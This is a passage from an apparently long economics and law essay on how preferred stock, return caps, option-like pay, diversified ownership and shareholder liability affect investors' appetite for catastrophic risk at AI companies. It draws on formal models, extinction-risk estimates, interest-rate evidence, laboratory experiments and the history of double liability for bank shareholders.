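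Sanga and Talley (2018), in *Fiduciary Obligations in the Presence of Multiple Classes of Stock*, found the same pattern in a formal model, where ordinary shareholders tend to keep a company going too long and preferred holders tend to close it too soon. Both models concern the total return to investors. An early sale is cautious in that sense, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the buyer continues the same dangerous work.

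Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capitalists use preferred stock to encourage founders to take more risks. Most of a venture fund's profit comes from one or two companies that grow enormously, and the fund can absorb the failure of the others, whereas a founder has most of her wealth in one company and may prefer to play safe.

In their model, investors put $20m into a start-up in return for participating preferred stock, which entitles them to get the $20m back first and then receive a share of what is left. The founder chooses between two strategies, each with four equally likely outcomes.

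| | Possible company values | Average | Left after the first $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk strategy | $12m, $20m, $25m, $75m | $33m | $0, $0, $5m, $55m |
| High-risk strategy | $0, $0, $50m, $150m | $50m | $0, $0, $30m, $130m |

If everyone held ordinary shares, this risk-averse founder would choose the low-risk strategy, since it always leaves her with something. With the liquidation preference, she gets nothing in the two worst outcomes under either strategy, and in the other two the risky strategy leaves far more to share. She in effect holds a call option whose strike price is the liquidation preference. She accepts the bargain partly because the investors offer benefits that the formula leaves out, such as a chance to sell some of her shares early or a soft landing if the company fails. Broughman and Wansley warn that employees, other shareholders and society then bear risks without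 compensation, for example when start-ups neglect legal compliance to grow faster.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of company. Fried and Ganor expect excessive caution mainly in companies that are neither failures nor great successes, because the preferred payoff is flat in that range. Broughman and Wansley describe companies that might become worth many times what investors put in, and leading AI developers resemble these much more closely. Venture contracts also typically require preferred holders to convert into ordinary shares when the company makes a sufficiently large public offering, which ends any caution the preference caused.

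The form of these contracts may have little to do with risk. Fried and Ganor point out that American tax rules penalise start-ups whose investors buy ordinary shares, and that venture capitalists in other countries often buy them.

### Tiers and hurdles

A tiered distribution can contain several options at once. The managers in the earlier example keep 20% of proceeds between $2bn and $7bn and half of anything beyond. In billions of dollars, their payoff is

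0.2·max(V − 2, 0) + 0.3·max(V − 7, 0)

The investors have sold the managers a fifth of a call option that starts to pay at $2bn and three tenths of another that starts to pay at $7bn.

A gamble appeals to the managers only if it could take the company past a hurdle. If the company is worth $5bn and a gamble would make it worth $4bn or $6bn with equal probability, the managers' expected payout is $0.6bn with or without the gamble. If the company is worth $6bn and is equally likely to move to $4bn or $8bn, the gamble raises their expected payout from $0.8bn to $0.95bn, because the gain takes the company past $7bn, into the tier where they keep half. The closer the company is to a hurdle from below, the smaller a gamble can be and still raise their expected payout.

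A share that gets smaller above a threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the managers receive half of the first $7bn and only 20% of the rest. The same gamble at $6bn reduces their average payout from $3bn to $2.85bn.

A simple formula compares appetites for the fast plan. If f(V) is what a holder receives from a company worth V, and a disaster leaves the holder with nothing, the highest chance of disaster that the holder will accept is

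1 − f($10bn) / f($10.5bn)

This is the gain from success as a fraction of what the holder would have at stake after success. The fraction is the same for a claim worth billions and a claim worth thousands if success raises both by the same percentage.

| Claim on the example company | Careful plan | Fast plan, if it succeeds | Highest chance of disaster accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ordinary shares | $10bn | $10.5bn | 4.8% |
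| First $5bn | $5bn | $5bn | 0% |
| Everything above $5bn | $5bn | $5.5bn | 9.1% |
| Managers, with shares that step up | $2.5bn | $2.75bn | 9.1% |
| Investors opposite those managers | $7.5bn | $7.75bn | 3.2% |
| Managers, with shares that step down | $4.1bn | $4.2bn | 2.4% |
| First $10bn and 2% of the rest | $10bn | $10.01bn | 0.1% |

For society, the limit is about 0.1%. A step down from half to a fifth brings the managers' limit only part of the way to that level. The last row shows that an investor who keeps everything up to $10bn can keep only about 2% of anything beyond that without wanting more risk than society does. A windfall commitment, which gives away a share of extremely large profits, resembles such a step down, and its effect also depends on the size of the share and where it begins.

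The table assumes that people care only about the final payout, so the rule that they gamble below a hurdle has exceptions. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of university lecture notes, includes a model by the economist Itamar Drechsler of a fund manager who earns a regular fee and a share of any rise in the fund above its previous peak. Investors dismiss the manager if the fund falls too far below that peak. As the fund falls, he takes less risk if investors are strict and he could live well off the regular fee but has poor prospects elsewhere, and more risk if investors are lenient and he can easily find another job. A well-paid manager who is below a hurdle and close to dismissal may therefore be especially careful.

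### When the holder is risk-averse

Volatility makes options more valuable, so paying managers in options encourages them to take more risk if they care only about average payoffs, or if they can sell the options or offset them with other investments. A manager who cares about more than the average and can't sell or offset the options has to bear the swings in their value, and so may not take more risk.

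Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best strategy for a risk-averse manager who controls a pool of assets, holds a call option on it, and can adjust its risk continuously until the day the option pays. He sometimes chooses less volatility than he would for his own money, and giving him more call options makes him reduce it further.

Leverage gives a manager who holds an option on the company a reason to reduce its risk. If a company is worth $10bn and an option pays whatever it is worth above $5bn, a 10% rise in the company's value raises the option's payoff by 20%, and a 10% fall cuts it by 20%. A manager whose wealth is all in the option, and who is comfortable with it swinging by 20%, would want the company to swing by only 10%. The larger the option's share of his wealth, the more he needs to reduce the company's swings.

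The same manager takes more risk when the assets do badly. In Carpenter's model, the volatility he chooses rises without limit as the value of the assets approaches zero. He never aims for a final value between zero and the option's fixed level, because it would pay him no more than a value of zero. He chooses a strategy that leaves the assets either worthless or well above that level.

In 2004 the economist Stephen Ross generalised the point by showing that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse person more willing to take risks. The curve of an option encourages risk, but the schedule's other effects can outweigh it. A schedule also magnifies or shrinks the swings its holder faces, and it makes the holder richer or poorer, which may change how much those swings matter.

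To see how far this should reassure anyone worried about catastrophes, suppose a manager at the example company has $20m elsewhere and, like the founder in the earlier calculation, values each doubling of her wealth equally. She is paid a percentage of the company's value above $9bn.

- If she gets 1%, she earns $10m under the careful plan or $15m if the fast plan succeeds, and she accepts a chance of disaster of up to about 28%.
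- If she gets 20%, she earns $200m or $300m, and her limit falls to about 14%.

Holding more options does make her more cautious, as Carpenter found. But if she held ordinary shares worth $200m under the careful plan, her limit would be only 1.8%. The fast plan raises the value of those shares by 5% and the value of her options by 50%, and no plausible degree of risk aversion offsets that difference. Carpenter's and Ross's results give good reason to doubt that options always increase everyday volatility. They are much less reassuring about a plan that nearly always brings a modest gain and very rarely brings ruin, especially if the options pay only above a level close to the company's current value.

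### Who makes the choice

A payoff affects what a company does only if the person who receives it can influence the decision. The investors with a $5bn cap would vote against the fast plan, but their opposition protects nobody if the residual claimant appoints the directors. Capping investors who already lack control may only make the risk more tempting to whoever has control.

Fried and Ganor compare two Delaware cases from 1997 that show how much can depend on who controls the board. Genta's preferred holders were entitled to $30m if the company closed, and closing it would have raised less than that. Ordinary shareholders controlled the board, which borrowed money to keep the company going. The court allowed this, even though it put the preferred holders' money at greater risk for the benefit of the ordinary shareholders. At Office Mart, preferred holders dominated the board and arranged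 a sale to Staples that paid the ordinary shareholders nothing. The court allowed that too.

Formal control can be hard to trace. In the research that Fried and Ganor review, venture capitalists held a majority of board seats in about 25% of start-ups and founders in about 15%. In the remaining 60%, directors whom both sides had agreed on held the deciding votes. Fried and Ganor suspect that many of these directors favour the venture capitalists, who can offer them seats on other boards. Weiss adds that an investor can have great influence without any seats if the company depends on its money or computing power. Directors who represent the public interest may give way to such an investor if the company would otherwise fail.

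Holders with opposite interests can also make a deal. In Fried and Ganor's example, the ordinary shareholders could prevent the early sale by giving half of their shares to the preferred holders. The preferred holders would then average $112.50 from staying independent, compared with $105 from selling. The ordinary shareholders would average $37.50, compared with $10 from selling. Fried and Ganor doubt that such deals happen often, because a start-up may have dozens of ordinary shareholders who know little about its prospects, and because many important decisions are too small to negotiate one by one. But in *Renegotiation of cash flow rights in the sale of VC-backed firms*, Broughman and Fried (2009) found sales of Silicon Valley companies in which preferred holders had given up part of what their contracts promised them.

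The parties to a return cap can strike the same kind of bargain, and it may be easier when there are only a few large parties. Raising the investors' cap from $5bn to about $5.051bn would make them indifferent between the two plans. Even with the higher cap, the charity would gain about $395m on average from the fast plan. The outsiders, who would lose $5bn on average, would not take part in the negotiation.

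## Theory: disasters that reach the investors themselves

So far, the example company's owners have not been among the victims of the disasters it causes. That assumption fits a founder with one company better than a pension fund with shares in thousands. A disaster that closes factories and ports costs the fund money because the fund owns part of the companies that run them, and a disaster that kills everyone would kill the shareholders too.

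### Owners of the whole market

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that investors who own a piece of nearly every large company should want to stop those companies from harming one another. According to a review of the article on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, any two competing firms have a more than 90% chance of sharing a shareholder that owns at least 5% of each. Condon's main example of such harm is climate change, and large investors have jointly pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions.

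In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) starts from the standard theory that investors can protect themselves against one company's failure by spreading their money across many companies, but not against systematic risk, which hits the whole market at once. Gordon therefore wants fund managers to work to reduce systematic risks, including climate change and financial instability.

Suppose an investor owns 5% of every listed company, including the example company, and $300bn of the $500bn of harm falls on the other listed companies. The fast plan then has two effects on the investor's average wealth:

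- Gain on the example company: 5% × $395m = about $20m
- Loss on the other companies: 5% × 1% × $300bn = $150m

The investor should oppose the plan. The size of the holding makes no difference, since someone with a millionth of every company would also lose about $7.60 for each dollar gained. Such investors would accept up to about a 0.16% chance of disaster, which is much closer to society's limit of 0.1% than to the 4.8% that other shareholders would accept. They also care how bad the disaster is, because their average loss would rise to $1.5bn if it were ten times larger and fell on the same victims in the same proportions.

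The form of the return hardly matters to such an investor. A 5% share of the first $5bn of the example company's value would lose $2.5m on average under the fast plan, and a 5% share of everything above $5bn would gain $22m. Both amounts are small compared with the $150m loss elsewhere.

An investor who owns the whole market also has less to gain from a race between companies. If the fast plan earns its extra $500m by taking customers from another listed company, the investor's loss on that company offsets the gain. Critics of common ownership worry that this weakens competition and harms consumers. Gordon replies that reducing systematic risk is different, because it protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders.

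### Why diversified owners may not prevent the disaster

Diversified investors still ignore harm outside their portfolios. If less than about $39.5bn of the $500bn in harm fell on listed companies, these investors would gain from the fast plan, even though other people would bear more than 90% of the harm. Deaths and ruined homes affect share prices only as much as they affect company profits. A disaster in a poor country with few listed companies might barely affect a global portfolio.

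Fund managers, who usually vote on savers' behalf, gain little by acting. If a manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, blocking the fast plan would save the fund's investors $130m on average but add only $65,000 a year to the manager's fees. The manager would first have to discover a 1% risk that the company may not have disclosed. Gilje, Gormley and Levit found that even the growth of index funds, which buy every share in a market, can give company managers less reason to consider harm to other firms, because some investors pay little attention to any one company.

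The law may also discourage funds from acting. Kahan and Rock (2023) argue that corporate law focuses on the interests of the single firm, so investors who press a company to protect their wider portfolios risk being sued. In a reply, Gordon (2023) accepts that current institutions and politics limit what fund managers can do, but he thinks law and practice have already moved beyond this focus on the single firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) gives the example of a Delaware court that let Sinclair take dividends from its subsidiary Sinven, although the payout did not maximise Sinven's value. Kahan and Rock's objection is weaker for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must consider people outside the company.

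The most serious difficulty is control. Condon argues that small shareholders can sometimes act together to steer a company away from maximum profit, but they can't do so if a founder holds most of the votes. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, conclude that controlling shareholders typically have weak financial reasons to take account of harm to others, and that government regulation therefore remains important. In the example, an investor with 5% of the company gains from the fast plan unless he also owns at least 0.66% of the other listed companies, and few founders own close to that much.

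A venture capital fund that owns a fifth of the company and no other listed shares would gain $79m on average. The pension funds and endowments that supply its money may hold shares across the whole market, but they usually have no say in how the venture fund votes.

### When the disaster kills everyone

If a disaster kills everyone, the lender, the preferred shareholder and the owner of the whole market all lose their lives as well as their investments. Since none of them would be paid anything, the form of the return can affect their appetite for this risk only through how much they would receive from success.

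Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth. He measures the benefit of consuming an amount c in a year with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū reflects how much people value being alive. The curvature γ sets how quickly extra money loses value as spending rises. If a person's spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

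Jones sets ū using American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If average consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7. An average American's utility is then 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7.

Someone offered a permanent rise in spending should accept a chance of immediate death of up to

1 − u(current spending) / u(spending after success)

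For an average American, this gives the following limits.

| Permanent rise in spending | Highest risk accepted if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Double | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Ten times | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% |

An investor who lives entirely off shares in the example company would gain about 5% if the fast plan succeeded. For that gain, she would accept a 0.8% risk of dying, compared with a 4.8% risk of losing her money. The curvature of her utility function matters little for a gain this small but a great deal for an enormous one. A return cap reduces the investor's appetite for risk by limiting her gain, while an employee with stock options might see her spending rise tenfold.

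Rich people have less to gain from extra spending. If γ is 2, someone who spends ten times the American average would accept only a 0.07% risk of death to spend 5% more. The model therefore predicts that wealthy founders and investors should be especially careful about extinction, unless they value money for something other than spending, such as power or philanthropy. They may also take the risk because they expect a rival to take it whatever they do. Even an investor who fully values her own life doesn't count the billions of people who would share the danger but not the gains.

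Jones considers a society in which everyone shares the gains. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a constant annual risk of extinction. Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the risk is 1%, society should stop when that value, which starts at 6, reaches 10.

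- If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.
- If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, so society should not start in either case. Jones stresses that he made up both annual risks for illustration.

In his second model, he replaces the annual danger with a single risk at the start and asks how large that risk could be before society should refuse AI. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

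| | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the limit for infinite consumption is 7.1% instead of the earlier 14.3%, because ordinary growth would eventually bring half that benefit. Longer lives raise the limits far more than extra consumption does, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

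Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many more future people would enjoy longer lives. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

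### Extinction risk and market prices

Hansmann and Kraakman expected shareholders who were liable for damages to mark down a company's shares as soon as they learned of a dangerous plan. The risk of extinction may not lower the share price in this way, because extinction would make every other asset worthless too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same future date depends only on what investors expect if they survive.

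Suppose the company's shares and a safe bond both pay out after the outcome of the fast plan is known. If the 1% disaster would destroy only the company, adopting the plan would raise the share price by 3.95% relative to the bond. If the disaster would kill everyone, the share price would rise by the full 5%, even if the chance of disaster were 50%. A manager whose pay depends on beating the market would therefore not be paid less for increasing the risk of extinction.

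Interest rates should contain more information, because people who expect to be either dead or much richer have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, illustrate this with a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures people's willingness to shift spending between years. The remaining term, ρ, combines impatience with the annual risk of extinction. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then 1% growth implies a real interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth implies 31%. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper again finds that faster growth and existential risk affect rates in the same way.

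In an online post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. Halperin gave that figure in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks it shows that investors are not confident of 30% growth in the next few decades, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

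A moderate risk of extinction would be just as hard to detect from interest rates. By the formula above, a constant risk of 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years, would add only about one percentage point to the interest rate. Economic growth that was one percentage point faster would have the same effect. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen three to four points since their pandemic low, probably because of monetary policy. Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower rates by encouraging people to save.

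The evidence from AI news is also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term US government bond yields fell around them, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. To explain the falls in a simple model, the average release would have to reduce either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and list other explanations, such as AI making wealthy people richer, so that they save more.

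Economists' predictions about interest rates also depend heavily on who gains from AI. Maresca (2025) found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that rates would rise substantially if households raced to build up wealth before AI arrived. In his later model, rates fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

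Share prices are an even less reliable guide. Chow and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction lowers them, while faster growth can raise them by increasing profits or lower them by raising interest rates. People might also buy AI shares as a hedge, to make up for income they would lose to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model of this, which AI agents developed from Chen's outline. Each year there is a 1% chance of a breakthrough that, if people survive it, cuts an ordinary household's consumption by a quarter. If extinction is impossible, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of breakthroughs cause extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the hedge is useless to people who don't survive. AI shares still trade at a premium, so investors' fear of losing their income would make it cheaper for AI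 companies to raise money.

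## Laboratory and field experiments on limited losses and option-like pay

Experimenters can test the theory by assigning payoffs at random. If one group then takes more risk than another, and the gap is too large to be chance, the payoff must be the cause. In ordinary business, people who like risk may choose contracts that reward it, which makes the effect of the contract hard to isolate. Most participants in these experiments were students who earned between €8 and €21 per session. Their choices are good evidence of an effect's direction, but not of its size in a company worth billions.

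### When a group shares the loss

In *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) put 112 German undergraduates into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a participant received €1.50 and faced a possible loss of €1. The loss was certain without prevention, but each cent spent on prevention cut its probability by two percentage points, so spending 50 cents eliminated the risk.

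When participants paid for their own losses, a cent of prevention saved two cents on average, so anyone who didn't enjoy risk should have spent the full 50. When the group split every loss equally, a cent saved the spender only half a cent and the other three members 1.5 cents between them, so a purely self-interested person would have spent nothing.

Participants spent an average of 88% of the maximum when they bore their own losses and 57% when the group shared them. The average chance of a loss was therefore about 12% in the first case and 43% in the second. The effect was large but much smaller than the gap between 100% and zero that theory predicted.

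Füllbrunn and Neugebauer think participants felt responsible for losses they imposed on the group. But this restraint weakened quickly. The proportion who spent nothing under shared losses rose from about 10% in the first round to about 30% in the tenth.

People outside a company probably can't count on as much restraint as the participants showed. A participant who caused a loss bore a quarter of it and depended on the same three people in every round. But the example company's owners would lose $10bn in a disaster that cost strangers $500bn.

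Sharing losses may also make people less attentive to the odds. In *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk* (2014), participants chose between certain and risky rewards, sometimes believing that another party would share any loss. As the title indicates, this belief made them less sensitive to how risky the gamble was.

### Liability when the injurer cannot pay

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to the example because the accidents were rare and the victim had no say. Students at the University of Jena earned their starting money by doing sums. Each of the 180 who qualified then made decisions as a potential injurer with 40 units, worth about €6.70. In each of up to ten rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and the injurer could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%.

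The experimenters varied the liability rule and the size of the victim's loss. A victim who lost 30 units could receive full compensation, but one who lost 50 could not, because the injurer never had that much. The table shows how often participants bought the safety measure.

| Rule | Theory's prediction | Injurer can pay in full | Injurer cannot pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
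| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

Liability made people more careful, but by less than theory predicted. It reduced the average chance of an accident from about 3% per round to about 2.3%. Buying the safety measure every time would have reduced it to 1%. The difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough that it could be due to chance.

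The injurer's inability to pay in full made no clear difference either. But the insolvency in this experiment was too mild to change what a self-interested person should do, so the result doesn't show that judgment-proof companies take enough care. The measure cost one unit and cut the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 units to lose, and participants always had at least 35. Someone with only 10 units would have spent one unit to save an average of 0.4. The example company, which could cover only 2% of the harm, is much more like that person.

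*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* describes an experiment in which two firms jointly caused a harm. They could invest to make it smaller, but might be unable to pay their shares of the damages. Insolvency led them to invest too little. It also affected whether the better rule was to make each firm pay only its own share or to make a solvent firm cover what an insolvent one could not pay.

About half of the participants paid to protect a stranger even without liability, the most surprising figure in the table. Most of them considered themselves helpful. Without liability, participants were about 16 percentage points less likely to buy the protective measure for each step towards selfishness on a seven-point self-rating scale. Under liability, self-rated selfishness made no clear difference. If companies and funds tend to promote people who pursue returns above all, the more selfish students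 are the better guide to what a board would do without liability.

It is unclear whether liability weakens voluntary concern for victims. In the second half of the experiment, participants bought safety more often when the victim had more to lose, but only if they faced no liability. Angelova and colleagues suspect that the legal rule displaced the other participants' concern. But in the experiment in *Laws and Norms*, where choices could also cost strangers money, liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour. Some of these rules were weakly enforced, with penalties too small to deter a self-interested person.

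### Option-like pay

Participants in those experiments did not always bear the full losses they caused. Holmen, Kirchler and Kleinlercher (2014), in *Do option-like incentives induce overvaluation?*, also changed the reward for success. They ran 18 markets of ten students each at universities in Gothenburg and Innsbruck. Each student started with 40 shares and 2,000 units of cash. At the end, each share had an 80% chance of paying 15 units and a 20% chance of paying 65, an average of 25.

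Some traders had linear pay, receiving one euro for every 200 units of final wealth. Others had option-like pay, receiving a guaranteed €8 plus about €2.19 for every 100 units above 3,000. A trader who held the starting portfolio would have averaged €15 under either scheme.

When all traders had linear pay, the median market price was 0.2% below the shares' average payout, compared with 50.9% above it when all had option-like pay. In mixed markets, where half the traders had each type of pay, the median was 25.5% above the average payout. There were only six markets of each type, so the difference between mixed and linear markets could be due to chance. Towards the end of the mixed markets, traders with option-like pay held about 51 shares, compared with 28 for those with linear pay.

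Traders with option-like pay had good reason to pay the high prices. Holmen and colleagues calculated that such a trader, if seeking the highest average earnings, should be willing to pay up to 39.4 units for a share. Selling all 40 shares at that price would earn him about €20.60 for certain. Spending all his cash on more shares would give him an 80% chance of earning €8 and a 20% chance of earning about €71, which averages almost the same. For a trader with linear pay, buying at that price instead of selling would lower average earnings by about €6.50.

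This is strong evidence that people understand an option-like contract and respond to it within minutes. However, these traders were betting on a rare gain, whereas the fast plan brings a modest gain nearly every time and, rarely, a disaster. In theory, option-like pay encourages both kinds of bet, but these markets tested only the first.

### Caps on traders' gains

In *The impact of different incentive schemes on asset prices*, Kleinlercher, Huber and Kirchler (2014) added a capped bonus and a scheme with penalties to the linear and bonus schemes. The price of the same asset differed by more than 100% between schemes, and was highest with an uncapped bonus and lowest with penalties.

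*Compensation Schemes, Liquidity Provision, and Asset Prices* (Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot, 2015) tests caps more directly. The experimenters ran 20 sessions of 10 to 12 students each in Frankfurt, pairing every trader with an investor who had 2,000 units (€10) to entrust to him. The trader received a wage of 2,000 units and half of any profit. In half the sessions, he also bore half of any loss. Separately, the experimenters capped the trader's bonus at 300 units in half the sessions.

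| Trader's pay if the pair ends with | 1,000 units | 3,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Shares losses, no cap | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Shares losses, cap | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| No share of losses, no cap | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| No share of losses, cap | 2,000 | 2,300 |

Prices stayed fairly close to the shares' expected payout when traders shared losses, but tended to rise towards the highest possible payout when they did not. In six of the ten sessions without shared losses, prices were still near or above that maximum in the final round, when a share would pay 24 units on average and 60 at most. The cap made no significant difference to prices.

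The experiment is nevertheless a weak test of a cap like the one in the example. Traders who bore no losses were gambling with someone else's money, and the cap only limited how much they could gain. The capped investors in the example have $5bn of their own at stake, so they are more like the capped traders who shared losses. But prices were already close to the expected payout when traders shared losses without a cap, which left little excess for a cap to remove.

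Even in theory, the effect of caps on prices is unclear, because capping what the trader can earn leaves more of the profit to the investor, who may then supply more money. The working paper predicted that caps would lower prices, but the published version predicts that they would raise them.

The investors' behaviour gives little reason to expect investors to restrain a trader who gambles. They gave more money to traders who bore no losses than to uncapped traders who shared losses, although in theory they should have given them less. They also added money after prices rose. Baghestanian and colleagues suspect that the investors wanted to profit from the bubble too.

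### Pay and beliefs about risk

Limited losses may change people's beliefs about a risk as well as their willingness to take it. In *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) found that participants invested more in the same investment, and were more optimistic that it would succeed, when failure could harm someone else. People who want to think well of themselves have a reason to believe that a gamble with other people's money is safe. The researchers attribute more than a third of the extra investment to this added optimism. Earlier experiments were less clear, and some found that limited liability increased risk-taking without changing beliefs.

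Experienced professionals show a similar bias. In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper had loan officers at Indian banks assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay depended strongly on how the loans turned out examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Protecting them from losses or delaying their pay weakened this effect. Officers also rated the same loans as less risky under more permissive schemes. Loan defaults are common and the bank bears the cost, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about catastrophes, but it makes the laboratory results harder to dismiss as the mistakes of students.

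Biased beliefs can lead owners to accept more danger than is in their own interest. Suppose the fast plan's true chance of disaster is 6%, which makes it worth $9.87bn to the example company's owners, less than the $10bn from the careful plan. If they persuade themselves that the chance is 4%, the fast plan appears to be worth $10.08bn and they choose it. Outside estimates of the risk would therefore help even the owners, as long as the people making them have a different payoff.

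### Learning about rare disasters from experience

People can also underestimate a rare danger for reasons unrelated to their contract. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of two options with people who learned about them by trying each one. In one problem, people chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most of those who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who learned from experience preferred the gamble, even though its average loss was slightly larger.

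Small samples explain much of the difference. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Recent outcomes also tend to influence people more than earlier ones, so someone who has seen the loss may still underweight it after a run of good results.

Experience is even more misleading when the probability of catastrophe is 1%. An investor who watched 20 companies with independent risks take the fast plan would have an 82% chance of seeing all 20 finish ahead of their careful rivals. If she then moved her money towards whatever had worked, she would reward the fast plan without deciding that the danger was acceptable.

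The contract can make this problem worse by reducing how much people learn from a loss when one does occur. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment, participants who had just suffered a loss spent about 6 cents more on prevention in the next round if they had borne it alone, and about 2.5 cents more if the group had shared it. Those who bore their own losses also tended to spend less after a round without a loss, and when disasters are rare, nearly every round is without one.

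A fixed standard of care may prevent some of this drift. Angelova and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter in which participants under strict liability took too much care at first and too little by the end. Under a negligence rule, with the standard set at about the right level, care remained stable over 35 rounds. Angelova's own participants did not become less careful under either rule, but they knew the exact odds and had an on-screen calculator for their chance of an accident.

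Hertwig's result does not imply that investors in AI companies underestimate the risk of catastrophe. They read about that risk in documents such as Anthropic's prospectus, and people who read about rare events often give them too much weight. But investors and managers also see how each new model performs after its release. The longer they go without a disaster, the more their own experience will offset the effect of the written warning, even if the danger is growing.

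## Natural experiments: what happened when owners' liability changed

Participants in a laboratory risk a few euros for an hour or two, and owners with a fortune at stake may behave differently. Economists can study such owners when a law changes how much some of them can lose and leaves similar owners alone. These cases are scarce because, as *Don't Leave Home Without It* points out, limited liability was already the norm by the time the modern corporation became the dominant form for large firms. The laws also weren't assigned at random, so differences between the two groups of owners may have other causes.

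### Double liability for bank shareholders

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability instead of the usual limited liability. If the bank failed, they could owe an extra sum up to the par value of their shares, the amount originally paid in for them. The holder of a $100 share could lose the share and owe another $100 to the bank's depositors and other creditors. Senator John Sherman, an architect of the national banking system of 1864, wanted the rule to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations" (quoted in Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*).

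Shareholders who sold their shares after a bank got into trouble remained liable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, could demand payment in several rounds so that depositors did not have to wait years for the end of a liquidation. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller calculated in 1992 that shareholders paid more than half of what regulators demanded between 1865 and 1934. The payments came to $68.4m, or 28.3% of creditors' losses in failed national banks. Even if every shareholder had paid in full, creditors would have borne more than 40% of the losses.

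A similar rule for the example company might make its owners pay up to $10bn after a disaster, on top of losing the company. The highest chance of disaster they would accept in the fast plan would then fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. If they expected to pay only half of that, it would fall to 3.2%.

Greater shareholder liability might not make banks as cautious as expected. Depositors who can collect from shareholders have less reason to watch what the bank does with their money, and people with little wealth might buy the shares because they have little to lose. Historians have found little sign that such people bought the shares. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings and a higher price for bank debt, so creditors apparently valued the protection.

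Early studies of risk-taking disagreed. In 1998 the economist Benjamin Esty compared 84 listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, where the law ranged from unlimited liability in California to ordinary limited liability in Missouri. Asset and share values swung more at the banks with limited liability. But a later study of about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 found smaller swings in asset values under limited liability.

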